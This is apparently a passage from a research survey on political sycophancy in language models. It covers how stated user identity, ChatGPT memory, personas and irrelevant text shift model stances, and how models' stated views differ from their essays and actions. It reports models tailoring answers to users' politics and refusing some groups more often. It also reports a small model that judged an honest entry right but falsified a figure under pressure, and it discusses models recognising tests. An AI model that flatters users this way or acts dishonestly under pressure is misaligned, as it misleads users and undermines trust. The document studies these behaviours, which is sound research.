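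The user's ideology also affected whether a model answered. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 26 per cent of questions from conservative users, 16 per cent from liberal users and 12 per cent from users with neutral politics. The researchers left Gemini out of this part of the study because it gave too few usable answers.

Earlier models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) describes research in which statements such as "I am a Democrat" swayed models' answers about an election. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that this effect occurs even in tests where users say nothing about themselves. They gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only the opening sentence, using lines such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

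The table shows the results for the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans by party. For each question, the researchers checked whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The shift towards Republicans was eight times as large as the shift towards Democrats, measured by distance from each party's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already infer that a user who gives no introduction wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94 per cent of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models predicted 75 per cent of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer.

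Another possible explanation for these replies is that the model considers the Democratic answer correct and expects the person asking to want the correct answer. The researchers also tried introducing the asker as a student with civics homework, a retiree, or an ordinary American. The student introduction made almost no difference. The other two moved answers to the right by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the usual left lean came mainly from trying to please academics, it should have shrunk more when a retiree asked. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that they haven't shown that the lean would disappear under a truly neutral prompt.

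The opening sentence is also ambiguous, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since the models that leaned furthest left also shifted the most to the right. But the same pattern would appear if the instruction brought all the models to roughly the same position, because those that started further left would have further to move.

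The eightfold difference doesn't hold in every study. In POLI-SHIFT, six of eight models moved further from their answers to politically neutral users when the user was liberal than when the user was conservative. GPT-6 Luna, for example, moved 0.51 points for liberals and 0.17 for conservatives. The two studies used different questions and baselines. On Törnberg and Schimmel's questions, the models started so close to Democrats that they had little room to move further left.

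A user can also state an opinion without giving an identity. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* reports an experiment in which 13 models were given news items with evidence for both sides of a policy question, followed by a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, or both. Models that moved a lot in response to opinions did not necessarily move a lot in response to identities. Together, the two usually had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The political types came from the Pew Research Center and included party leanings, so these results don't contradict the weak effects of race and age in POLI-SHIFT.

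### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* describes how ChatGPT retains users' opinions and preferences across conversations, through its memory and the custom instructions they write. A test that sends questions to a model directly, outside the chat app, leaves out this information.

Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a Princeton team tested ChatGPT's memory feature in the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension sent the same political questions through each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which were not told the memory setting, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

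Asking twice with memory and twice without it let the team separate the effect of memory from random variation. For example, if the answers score −2 and −1 with memory and 0 both times without it, answers from different settings differ by 1.5 points on average. Answers from the same setting differ by 0.5 on average, because one pair differs by 1 and the other by 0. Subtracting 0.5 from 1.5 leaves a difference of 1 point due to memory.

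The real effect was much smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party on average. The judges found only two direct recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The team attributes the slant mainly to what the answers emphasised, since it found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab item with the same title, quotes the project's statement that answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

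The average change can be small even when the answers for a few people change a lot. In one example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3.

These results are preliminary, and CITP's repost of the article (2026) still carried a warning on 18 November that the numbers might change. The participants sent questions that the researchers had written, so the study doesn't measure the effect of participants' own wording. Turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, since the model can often still receive the user's name and approximate location. Researchers at MIT are also studying how election answers vary by user, and Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they consider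 it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

### How far a persona can move a model

Hints from users show how much a model's stance shifts in ordinary use. To find the limits of that shift, researchers assign the model a persona, for example by telling it to answer as a revolutionary socialist.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models that were prompted with 200,000 invented personas. The personas described roles, backgrounds and interests, with no added political labels. The smallest models' answers covered 14 to 35 per cent of the compass, and the largest models' answers covered up to 49 per cent. Adding explicit right-wing authoritarian labels moved every model in the intended direction, but left-wing libertarian labels moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics. Debevc and colleagues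 also found that larger models' answers spread out more, especially in the Gemma family, and that only larger models made use of longer persona descriptions.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models with 12 political personas, each at one of three levels of intensity. The persona accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation in economic positions, and the choice of model for less than 3 per cent. The persona figure is high partly because the researchers chose personas with widely differing political positions. The model figure is more informative, since a model that refused to adopt the personas would have stood out.

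The study also shows that whether models are easier to move to the right depends on whether one measures how far they move or how close they get to the target. On a map with scales from 0 to 100, the most extreme economic right-wing persona moved models by 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them by 38. But the models finished closer to their target under the left-wing persona, 8 points away compared with 11. Most of the models started on the left, so they had further to travel to the right.

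More extreme instructions did not always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with the radical persona than with the persona one level milder. The models also rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, even in small trials that asked for this combination. The range of positions a model can take may therefore have gaps. Both this study and the one with 200,000 personas used multiple-choice questions, which can exaggerate shifts in stance because they don't allow mixed answers.

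### Irrelevant text

Even text with no political content can shift the political opinions a model expresses. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each proposition from the Political Compass Test. Six of the articles were about everyday objects, such as a sink or a chair, six about music genres, and six about American presidents. They combined each paragraph with ten ways of asking the question and four prompts meant to force an opinion, to avoid being misled by a shift that came from one particular wording.

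Seemingly unrelated paragraphs shifted the model's positions in consistent directions. The written answers suggest some of the reasons. After the article on heavy metal, the model sometimes wrote as a fan and praised rebellion. After the one on sinks, it compared economic systems to a sink in one answer, and in another it wrote as the sink and said it had no personal beliefs.

The main results come from a small Llama model that had been altered to stop it from refusing, so current models may be less affected by irrelevant text. The experiment still suggests a useful check for other studies, which is to compare the effect of a user's biography with that of an unrelated paragraph of the same length. If the biography moves an answer by 0.3 points and a paragraph about chairs moves it by 0.2, most of the shift may have nothing to do with the user's politics.

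### Reporting a region

The table shows invented scores for one model's texts about the charge on cars, on the scale from −2 (completely against) to +2 (completely for). Each score is the average of many answers.

| Prompt | Average stance | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | +0.4 | |
| "Clean air charge" | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| "Driver tax" | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| User supports the charge | +0.9 | +0.5 |
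| User opposes the charge | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Paragraph about chairs | +0.5 | +0.1 |

A report on this model needs three main results:

- **Baseline:** +0.4, slightly in favour of the charge.
- **Range:** from −0.5 to +0.9 across these prompts.
- **Direction:** towards the user's side every time, by an average of 0.35 points for loaded terms and 0.7 for stated views.

The paragraph about chairs moved the average by only 0.1, so distraction is unlikely to explain the larger shifts. The report should also give the refusal rate for each prompt, because a model that refuses one side's users more often treats the two sides differently even if its average stance stays the same.

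The model's stance moved 0.9 points toward the opponent and 0.5 points toward the supporter. If the opponent's position is −1 and the supporter's is +1, the model still ended closer to the supporter (0.1 points away) than to the opponent (0.5 points away), so the larger shift doesn't mean it is more sycophantic toward opponents.

The range depends on which prompts the researcher includes. Adding a persona who hates all taxes might extend it to −1.8, but few users would see such an answer, so it is better to report the ranges for ordinary users and assigned personas separately. If the researcher adds a second issue, such as rent caps, each prompt gives a point on a two-dimensional map, and the points together outline the region the model's answers cover.

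### Mirroring or a reasonable response

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues worry that people with opposing views will receive systematically different accounts of the same issue, which could reinforce their divisions. Bućan and colleagues point out that the same flexibility is useful, because an assistant that writes or argues on someone's behalf must be able to adopt that person's values. Neither study tested how the answers affect users.

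Which reading is right depends largely on what the user asked for. If a driver asks for a letter against the charge, the letter should be one-sided. If a night nurse asks how the charge will affect them, an answer about night shifts is more useful than a general one. But if the driver and the nurse both ask whether traffic has fallen, they should get the same answer.

The persona studies are closest to the driver's letter because they told the models to adopt a view, so the results show flexibility more than flattery. Loaded questions are harder to judge, because a model can fairly explain how immigration might lower wages, but it would be unfair to treat a disputed claim as settled. The biography results look more like mirroring, since the survey question did not change. Even so, a model might take a first-person profile followed by a survey question as a request to predict that person's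 answer.

The Princeton study avoids this ambiguity because its prompts did not state the user's politics. Some of the change in slant it found may still be reasonable, since a user who asks how to vote may want ChatGPT to consider what it knows about their priorities. But memory changed the slant most for questions about the news, such as what happened at a Trump rally, and it is much harder to see why that answer should depend on the user's party.

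Researchers could test this by showing a Democrat the account of the rally that ChatGPT wrote for a Republican, and vice versa, then asking whether each account left out anything important. If both readers found both accounts complete, the accounts would differ mostly in emphasis. If each account omitted facts that were awkward for its own user's party, the harmful reading would be much more convincing.

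## Whether stated and implied stances agree

In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never gave a view when test users asked whether abortion should be legal. In a separate test by The Washington Post, 43 per cent of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The two tests used different questions, settings and ways of scoring, any of which could explain the contrast, so the results do not establish that the model has an opinion and hides it.

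### What a fair comparison holds constant

To compare stated and implied stances, a researcher needs to keep the model version, the wording of the issue, the information about the user and the response scale the same, including the option to stay neutral. Only how directly the model is asked for its stance should change. For example, the researcher could ask "Should the city charge cars?" in one conversation and offer the answers "yes", "no" and "no position". In another, the researcher could ask the model to choose the opening sentence of an essay about the charge from one in favour, one against and one balanced. Both replies are choices among three options, so nobody has to label the stance of a text.

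The closest example of such a design is about morality, not politics. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether small open models act on their own moral judgement. Each model chose among the same options in two separate conversations, once in the position of a person under pressure and once when asked what that person should do. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can enter a false waiting time to secure a bonus that pays for three jobs. OLMo-3-7B consistently judged the honest entry to be right but entered the false figure in 20 of 32 runs.

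Each scenario also had a twin without the pressure. If *act* and *judge* are the probabilities that the model picks the wrong option in each role, the effect of the pressure is:

E = (*act* − *judge*) with pressure − (*act* − *judge*) without pressure

Reblitz-Richardson also checked that the test could detect a large gap by ordering each model to choose the wrong option. The table gives the results in percentage points.

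| Model | Effect of pressure | 95% interval | Gap when ordered to do wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 | 62 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 | 50 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 | 52 |

The paper's headline figure is much larger than the gaps in the table. OLMo took the action it had judged wrong in one in five scenarios, but these scenarios were selected for how the model had acted. The model also wrote out its reasoning before making its judgement, but chose its action immediately. In the table, the scenarios were not selected in this way and each reply was a single letter. Two of the five models still had a small gap.

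### Neutral answers and one-sided essays

Suppose a model answers 100 direct questions about the charge and writes 100 essays about it:

| | Pro | Neutral | Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 8 | 90 | 2 |
| Essays | 60 | 30 | 10 |

If pro counts as +1 and con as −1, the average is +0.06 for the answers and +0.50 for the essays. The clear difference is that the model takes a side much less often in the answers. When it does take a side, it is usually pro, in 8 of 10 answers and 60 of 70 essays. The direction may therefore agree, but ten answers are too few to be sure, because the true share in favour could be anywhere from about half to 94 per cent.

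A hidden opinion in favour of the charge would fit these counts, but so would other explanations:

- An essay usually needs an argument, whereas a direct question can have a neutral answer.
- The developer trained the model to keep its opinions to itself, and the model openly says so.
- The researcher counted refusals as neutral answers.
- The essay prompt used a favourable name, such as "clean air charge".
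- The model writes in favour of whatever the prompt proposes.
- The model treats a request for an essay as a sign that the user supports the charge.
- Most of the available evidence favours the charge, so an accurate essay does too.
- The labeller mistakes balanced essays for supportive ones.

Some of these explanations are easy to check. The researcher could request essays about abolishing the charge to see whether the model simply favours whatever the prompt proposes. The researcher could also add "Take a side" to the direct question and "You may stay neutral" to the essay prompt. If the gap closes when both prompts contain the same instruction, it came mostly from the difference in the tasks.

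### Association tests

Much of the evidence that models are neutral explicitly and biased implicitly concerns social groups. Psychologists developed the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair, for example, women's names with "career" or "family". Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, replaced reaction times with choices. Their prompt contains two group names and a list of words, and the model writes one of the names after each word. The score is:

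Bias = share of group *a*'s words that fit its stereotype + share of group *b*'s words that fit its stereotype − 1

If a model assigns four negative words and one positive word to drivers, and one negative word and four positive words to cyclists, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

GPT-4 did well on an explicit benchmark, choosing "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time when questions about social groups lacked the information needed to answer them. But in one association test, it paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biases for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

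Unlike the other test, the association prompt had no "not enough info" option. Some of the result for race may also reflect associations with colours rather than people, because the associations were strongest for the words "black" and "dark", weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. But GPT-4 also showed bias when the researchers asked it to match invented people to roles, more often suggesting the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's.

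Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test more directly in *Explicit vs. Implicit*. In the implicit test, a model completed a sentence linking one name to "career" and another to "family", choosing from a shuffled list of five men's and five women's names. A reply counted as stereotyped only if both names fitted the stereotype. In the explicit test, the model rated a sentence that made the same link about men and women, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A reply counted as stereotyped only if the model chose one of the two "agree" options. The table shows the share of stereotyped replies for three of the six subjects.

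| Model | Occupations and gender: implicit | Explicit | Age: implicit | Explicit | Race: implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
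| Llama 2 70B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Every implicit score is higher than the explicit score beside it, but zero means different things in the two tests. A model that always answers "neutral" scores 0 on the explicit test. The implicit test has no neutral answer, so a model that picks two names at random scores about 0.28. A model that always picks one name from each group but puts them in random order scores 0.5. All the implicit scores for race are below 0.5, so they are weak evidence of a stereotype.

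The scores for occupations are far above chance, but Zhao and colleagues used American employment statistics to choose occupations that one sex dominates. A model that links a man's name to a mostly male job could therefore be reproducing a stereotype or a fact about the workforce.

Larger Llama models had lower explicit and higher implicit scores. Without post-training, the largest scored 0.03 on the explicit test and 0.72 on the implicit test. The researchers then trained two small Llama models on people's preferences for harmless answers. Explicit scores fell to almost zero, while implicit scores stayed roughly stable. Oddly, though, the post-trained version of the largest model averaged a much higher 0.21 on the explicit test.

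### Judging a writer by dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed models tweets in African American English and the same tweets in standardised American English, and asked what the writer was like without naming any group. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in the first version and "I am so happy" in the second.

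The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", but when the prompt asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive. The dialect also affected decisions in hypothetical trials. When a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent if it was in standardised English.

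Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to +2, the favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, so the gap between the two widened.

The study controls well for meaning, since the paired tweets differ only in dialect. The researchers also tried other dialects and text with errors, and neither fully explained the result. But the direct questions are about African Americans in general, while the indirect ones are about the writer of one tweet. All the models are also several years old.

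### Why two studies seem to disagree

Zhao and colleagues found a large gap between explicit and implicit bias, but Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, found that the two pointed in similar directions for most models. Löhr and colleagues studied political bias, but the results differ mainly because the two studies compared different things.

Löhr and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight models. For the explicit measure, they prompted each model in English to answer as, for example, "a Czech speaking person". For the implicit measure, they gave the questionnaire in Czech without a persona. In both cases, they recorded how far the answers moved from the model's usual position.

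| Study | "Explicit" | "Implicit" | What the study compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Answers to benchmarks about social groups | Pairing words with groups | Whether bias appears in each test |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rating a sentence about two groups | Choosing names to complete the sentence | How often each test gives a stereotype |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Describing a named group | Describing the writer of a text in dialect | How favourable the descriptions are |
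| Löhr and colleagues | Answering in English as a member of a group | Answering in the group's language | How far and in which direction answers move |

With the Czech persona, GPT-4.1-mini moved 0.26 to the right on the economic scale and 0.35 towards authoritarian positions on the social one. It moved further in the same directions, by 0.49 and 0.57, when the test itself was in Czech. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception in that a French persona hardly moved it, though the French questionnaire moved it by 0.24 and 0.22.

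Both conditions required the model to agree or disagree with the same propositions, so, unlike in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, a difference in scale could not create a gap. But neither condition measured an implied stance, because the model answered a political questionnaire both times. The agreement shows that naming a language and using it often have similar effects, not that the model's essays would match its answers.

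### From social groups to political issues

An association between a group and a trait is not a stance on a policy, and its direction can vary between models. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) used networks of associated words and found that Llama 3 linked anger, disgust, fear and sadness more with Democrats, while Mistral and people linked them more with Republicans. Claude Haiku was nearly neutral. Löhr and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 had the strongest left-libertarian lean of their eight models. The two studies used different versions of Llama, but a researcher who inferred Llama's policy views from its word associations would probably have wrongly placed it on the right.

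Paired political topics are a closer test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* looks for "covert political bias", which is visible only when two answers are compared. In one pair, GPT-5.5 stated no political position in either answer, but the answers differed. Asked to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms done by Christian institutions. Asked to criticise Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations.

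A judge model scored how evenly each model treated pairs of topics such as gun control and the right to bear arms. The scores of the leading models ranged from 25 per cent for Grok 4.3 to 47 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, where 100 would mean no detectable difference in rhetoric. Not every difference is a bias, because two topics can have different histories and critics. The test does not include questions about the model's own view of each topic, so it shows that a model without a stated stance can write unevenly, but not how far a model's stated and implied stances differ.

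### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which appear in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial differences between stated values and actions in six models, which varied by value, culture and topic.

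In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models and 55 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and choose responses to situations from Reddit. The correlation between reported values and choices was weak in both groups, at about 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. A weak match is therefore not unique to language models, and it does not show that anything is hidden.

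The models' choices in those situations were almost identical, whereas people's varied widely, which makes correlations across models hard to interpret. In the Swiss study by Barmettler, a model's position on the voting guide did not predict its position in the referendums (correlation −0.25). But only eight models took both tests, so the true correlation could be anything from about −0.8 to +0.55. If all the models hold nearly the same position on the voting guide, the small differences between them will predict little. Both tests also asked the models directly, so the study compares abstract with concrete questions, not stated with implied stances.

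Allowing neutral answers can change such results completely. *Mind the Gap*, which shares its main title with a study of Asian public opinion, tested how well 24 models' rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, matched their choices in dilemmas. The researchers varied whether models could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

| Question about values | Dilemma | Match between the two rankings |
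|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Forcing a model to rank two values it treats alike adds noise, so leaving out its neutral answers improved the match between its stated values and its choices. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models chose them so often that few decisive choices remained. Those choices are too few to rank 16 values reliably, so a correlation near zero does not mean that the choices contradict the stated values.

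Most of these studies ask a model what it would do, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers had to perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences among questions and kinds of work. Random choices would not have matched across so many models, but a preference for one task over another is very different from an opinion about taxes.

### Four explanations of the gap

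Each of four common explanations makes a different prediction about the model that answers neutrally and writes essays in favour of the charge.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Post-training affects first-person claims more than the choice of content | The gap opens during post-training, and closes if developers also train for balanced content |
| The formats measure different things | The gap shrinks when both tasks offer the same choices and the same room to reason |
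| The model recognises tests | Its direct answers become less neutral in an ordinary conversation, or its essays more neutral in an obvious test |
| The labeller makes errors | The gap shrinks when people label the essays, and disappears when nothing needs labelling |

The results on human feedback and dialect fit the post-training explanation well, as does Zhao and colleagues' experiment training small models. But post-training does not always produce a gap. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 start from the same weights, the numbers a model learns in its first stage of training. In Reblitz-Richardson's test, pressure produced a gap between judgement and action in Meta's model but had no detectable effect on Tulu 3.

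Developers can also train the content itself. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, training on about 1,000 prompts raised a small Qwen model's score for even-handed rhetoric from 21 to 62 per cent. The explanation therefore plausibly describes what many developers have trained for so far, but it does not set a limit on what post-training can do.

There is strong evidence that test format affects how well stated and implied stances match. *Mind the Gap* found that adding neutral options alone changed the size and even the sign of the match. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo leaned 5.5 points more towards the wrong option when it acted without pressure than when it judged. The gap became −3.8 points when the prompt left out the markers that normally separate a user's words from the model's.

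Agreement also depends on how much room a model has to reason. Thinking about the stakes before acting brought the actions of both OLMo and Meta's Llama closer to their own judgements. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations when given a follow-up prompt. The association test normally allows only the word pairs as an answer, so some "implicit" bias may appear because the model has no room to add a caveat.

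OLMo and Meta's Llama still had small gaps between stated and implied stances when both replies were a single letter, so format does not fully explain the difference. The effects of format are also inconsistent. In 2024, GPT-3.5 reversed its position on many propositions between multiple choice and free text, while in the POLI-SHIFT experiments loaded terms shifted multiple-choice answers more than texts.

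How much test recognition contributes is less clear. Törnberg and Schimmel asked models who was probably behind a political questionnaire, and most replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they introduced the asker as an academic auditing AI, the share of answers closer to Democrats changed by at most five percentage points, with no consistent direction. This could be because the models already assumed the asker was an auditor, or because an auditor makes no difference to their answers.

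Reblitz-Richardson presented the moral scenarios to OLMo as a safety evaluation. Without pressure, the gap shrank by about one point, and the effect of pressure did not detectably change. OLMo is a small model, so this is weak evidence about leading ones. A better political test would hide the direct question in a long, ordinary conversation and label the essay prompt as part of an audit, then check whether either change closes the gap.

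Labelling errors can distort results for essays, but they can't explain gaps in tests where the model picks a letter or a name. The errors would also have to be very large to produce the hypothetical essay counts. If only 30 of the 100 essays favoured the charge, the labeller would have to mistake 30 of the 70 neutral or opposed essays for support. Good labellers confuse a reservation with a one-sided text much more often than they see support where there is none, though a prompt with many implicit arguments could produce worse errors.

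No study has yet tested all four explanations on the same political issues. In their IssueBench experiments, for example, Röttger and colleagues measured the stances of texts on 212 issues but did not ask the models for their own views on those issues.

### One opinion or a new stance each time

Researchers interpret these results in two broad ways. Some hold that a model has an underlying opinion on an issue, which each test measures with some error. Others hold that a model has no stance until a prompt produces one, so a different prompt can produce a different but equally genuine stance.

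The views make different predictions when a model faces several issues in several formats. These invented scores run from −2 (completely against) to +2 (completely for):

| Model and issue | Direct question | Essay | Advice to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, charge cars | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Model P, cap rents | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Model Q, charge cars | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Model Q, cap rents | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

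Model P's essays always score 0.6 points higher than its direct answers, and it favours the charge over rent caps by 0.8 points in every format. A researcher could subtract the format's effect and treat what remains as an opinion. This correction doesn't work for model Q, because it favours the charge in two formats and rent caps in the third.

The most direct evidence for an underlying opinion is in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, which covers 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Moore, Deshpande and Yang checked whether answers stayed the same across paraphrases, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent on all four measures. They were at least as consistent as the human participants, who were tested only on paraphrases and related questions. Open-ended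 answers were usually somewhat less consistent than multiple-choice ones.

A model can be consistent without having an opinion. The study compares the probabilities of "supports" and "opposes" across questions, so a model that gave each of them 50 per cent every time would look perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why models without post-training were more consistent than post-trained ones. The measure for related questions can also count a coherent view as inconsistent, such as thinking euthanasia immoral but wanting it to be legal.

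One sentence from a self-described conservative Republican made all six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study match Republicans more often than Democrats. This is some of the best evidence that stances form in each interaction. A fixed opinion measured with a little error would not change like this, unless the models took the sentence as an instruction to play a role.

The language of a prompt can have a similar effect without any instruction. In the Swiss referendums, Barmettler found that Mistral Large voted yes on 17 per cent of proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, although it refused 42 per cent of the questions in Romansh. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

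But the same studies contain evidence for the other view. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 98 per cent of the referendums. Alali and colleagues tested nine models on 24 political issues with five prompting techniques, and some positions changed while others stayed the same. All of Törnberg and Schimmel's models leaned left on three questionnaires when the user gave no identity. This consistent lean could reflect an opinion, or the same response to the same kind of imagined user.

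Neither view needs to hold for every model and issue. On related questions about women's rights, Llama 3 was almost perfectly consistent, scoring 0 on a measure of inconsistency that runs to 0.46. It is reasonable to say that it supports women's rights, at least across the prompts in that study. On euthanasia it scored about 0.4, so a single score for its opinion would mostly depend on which question the researcher asked.
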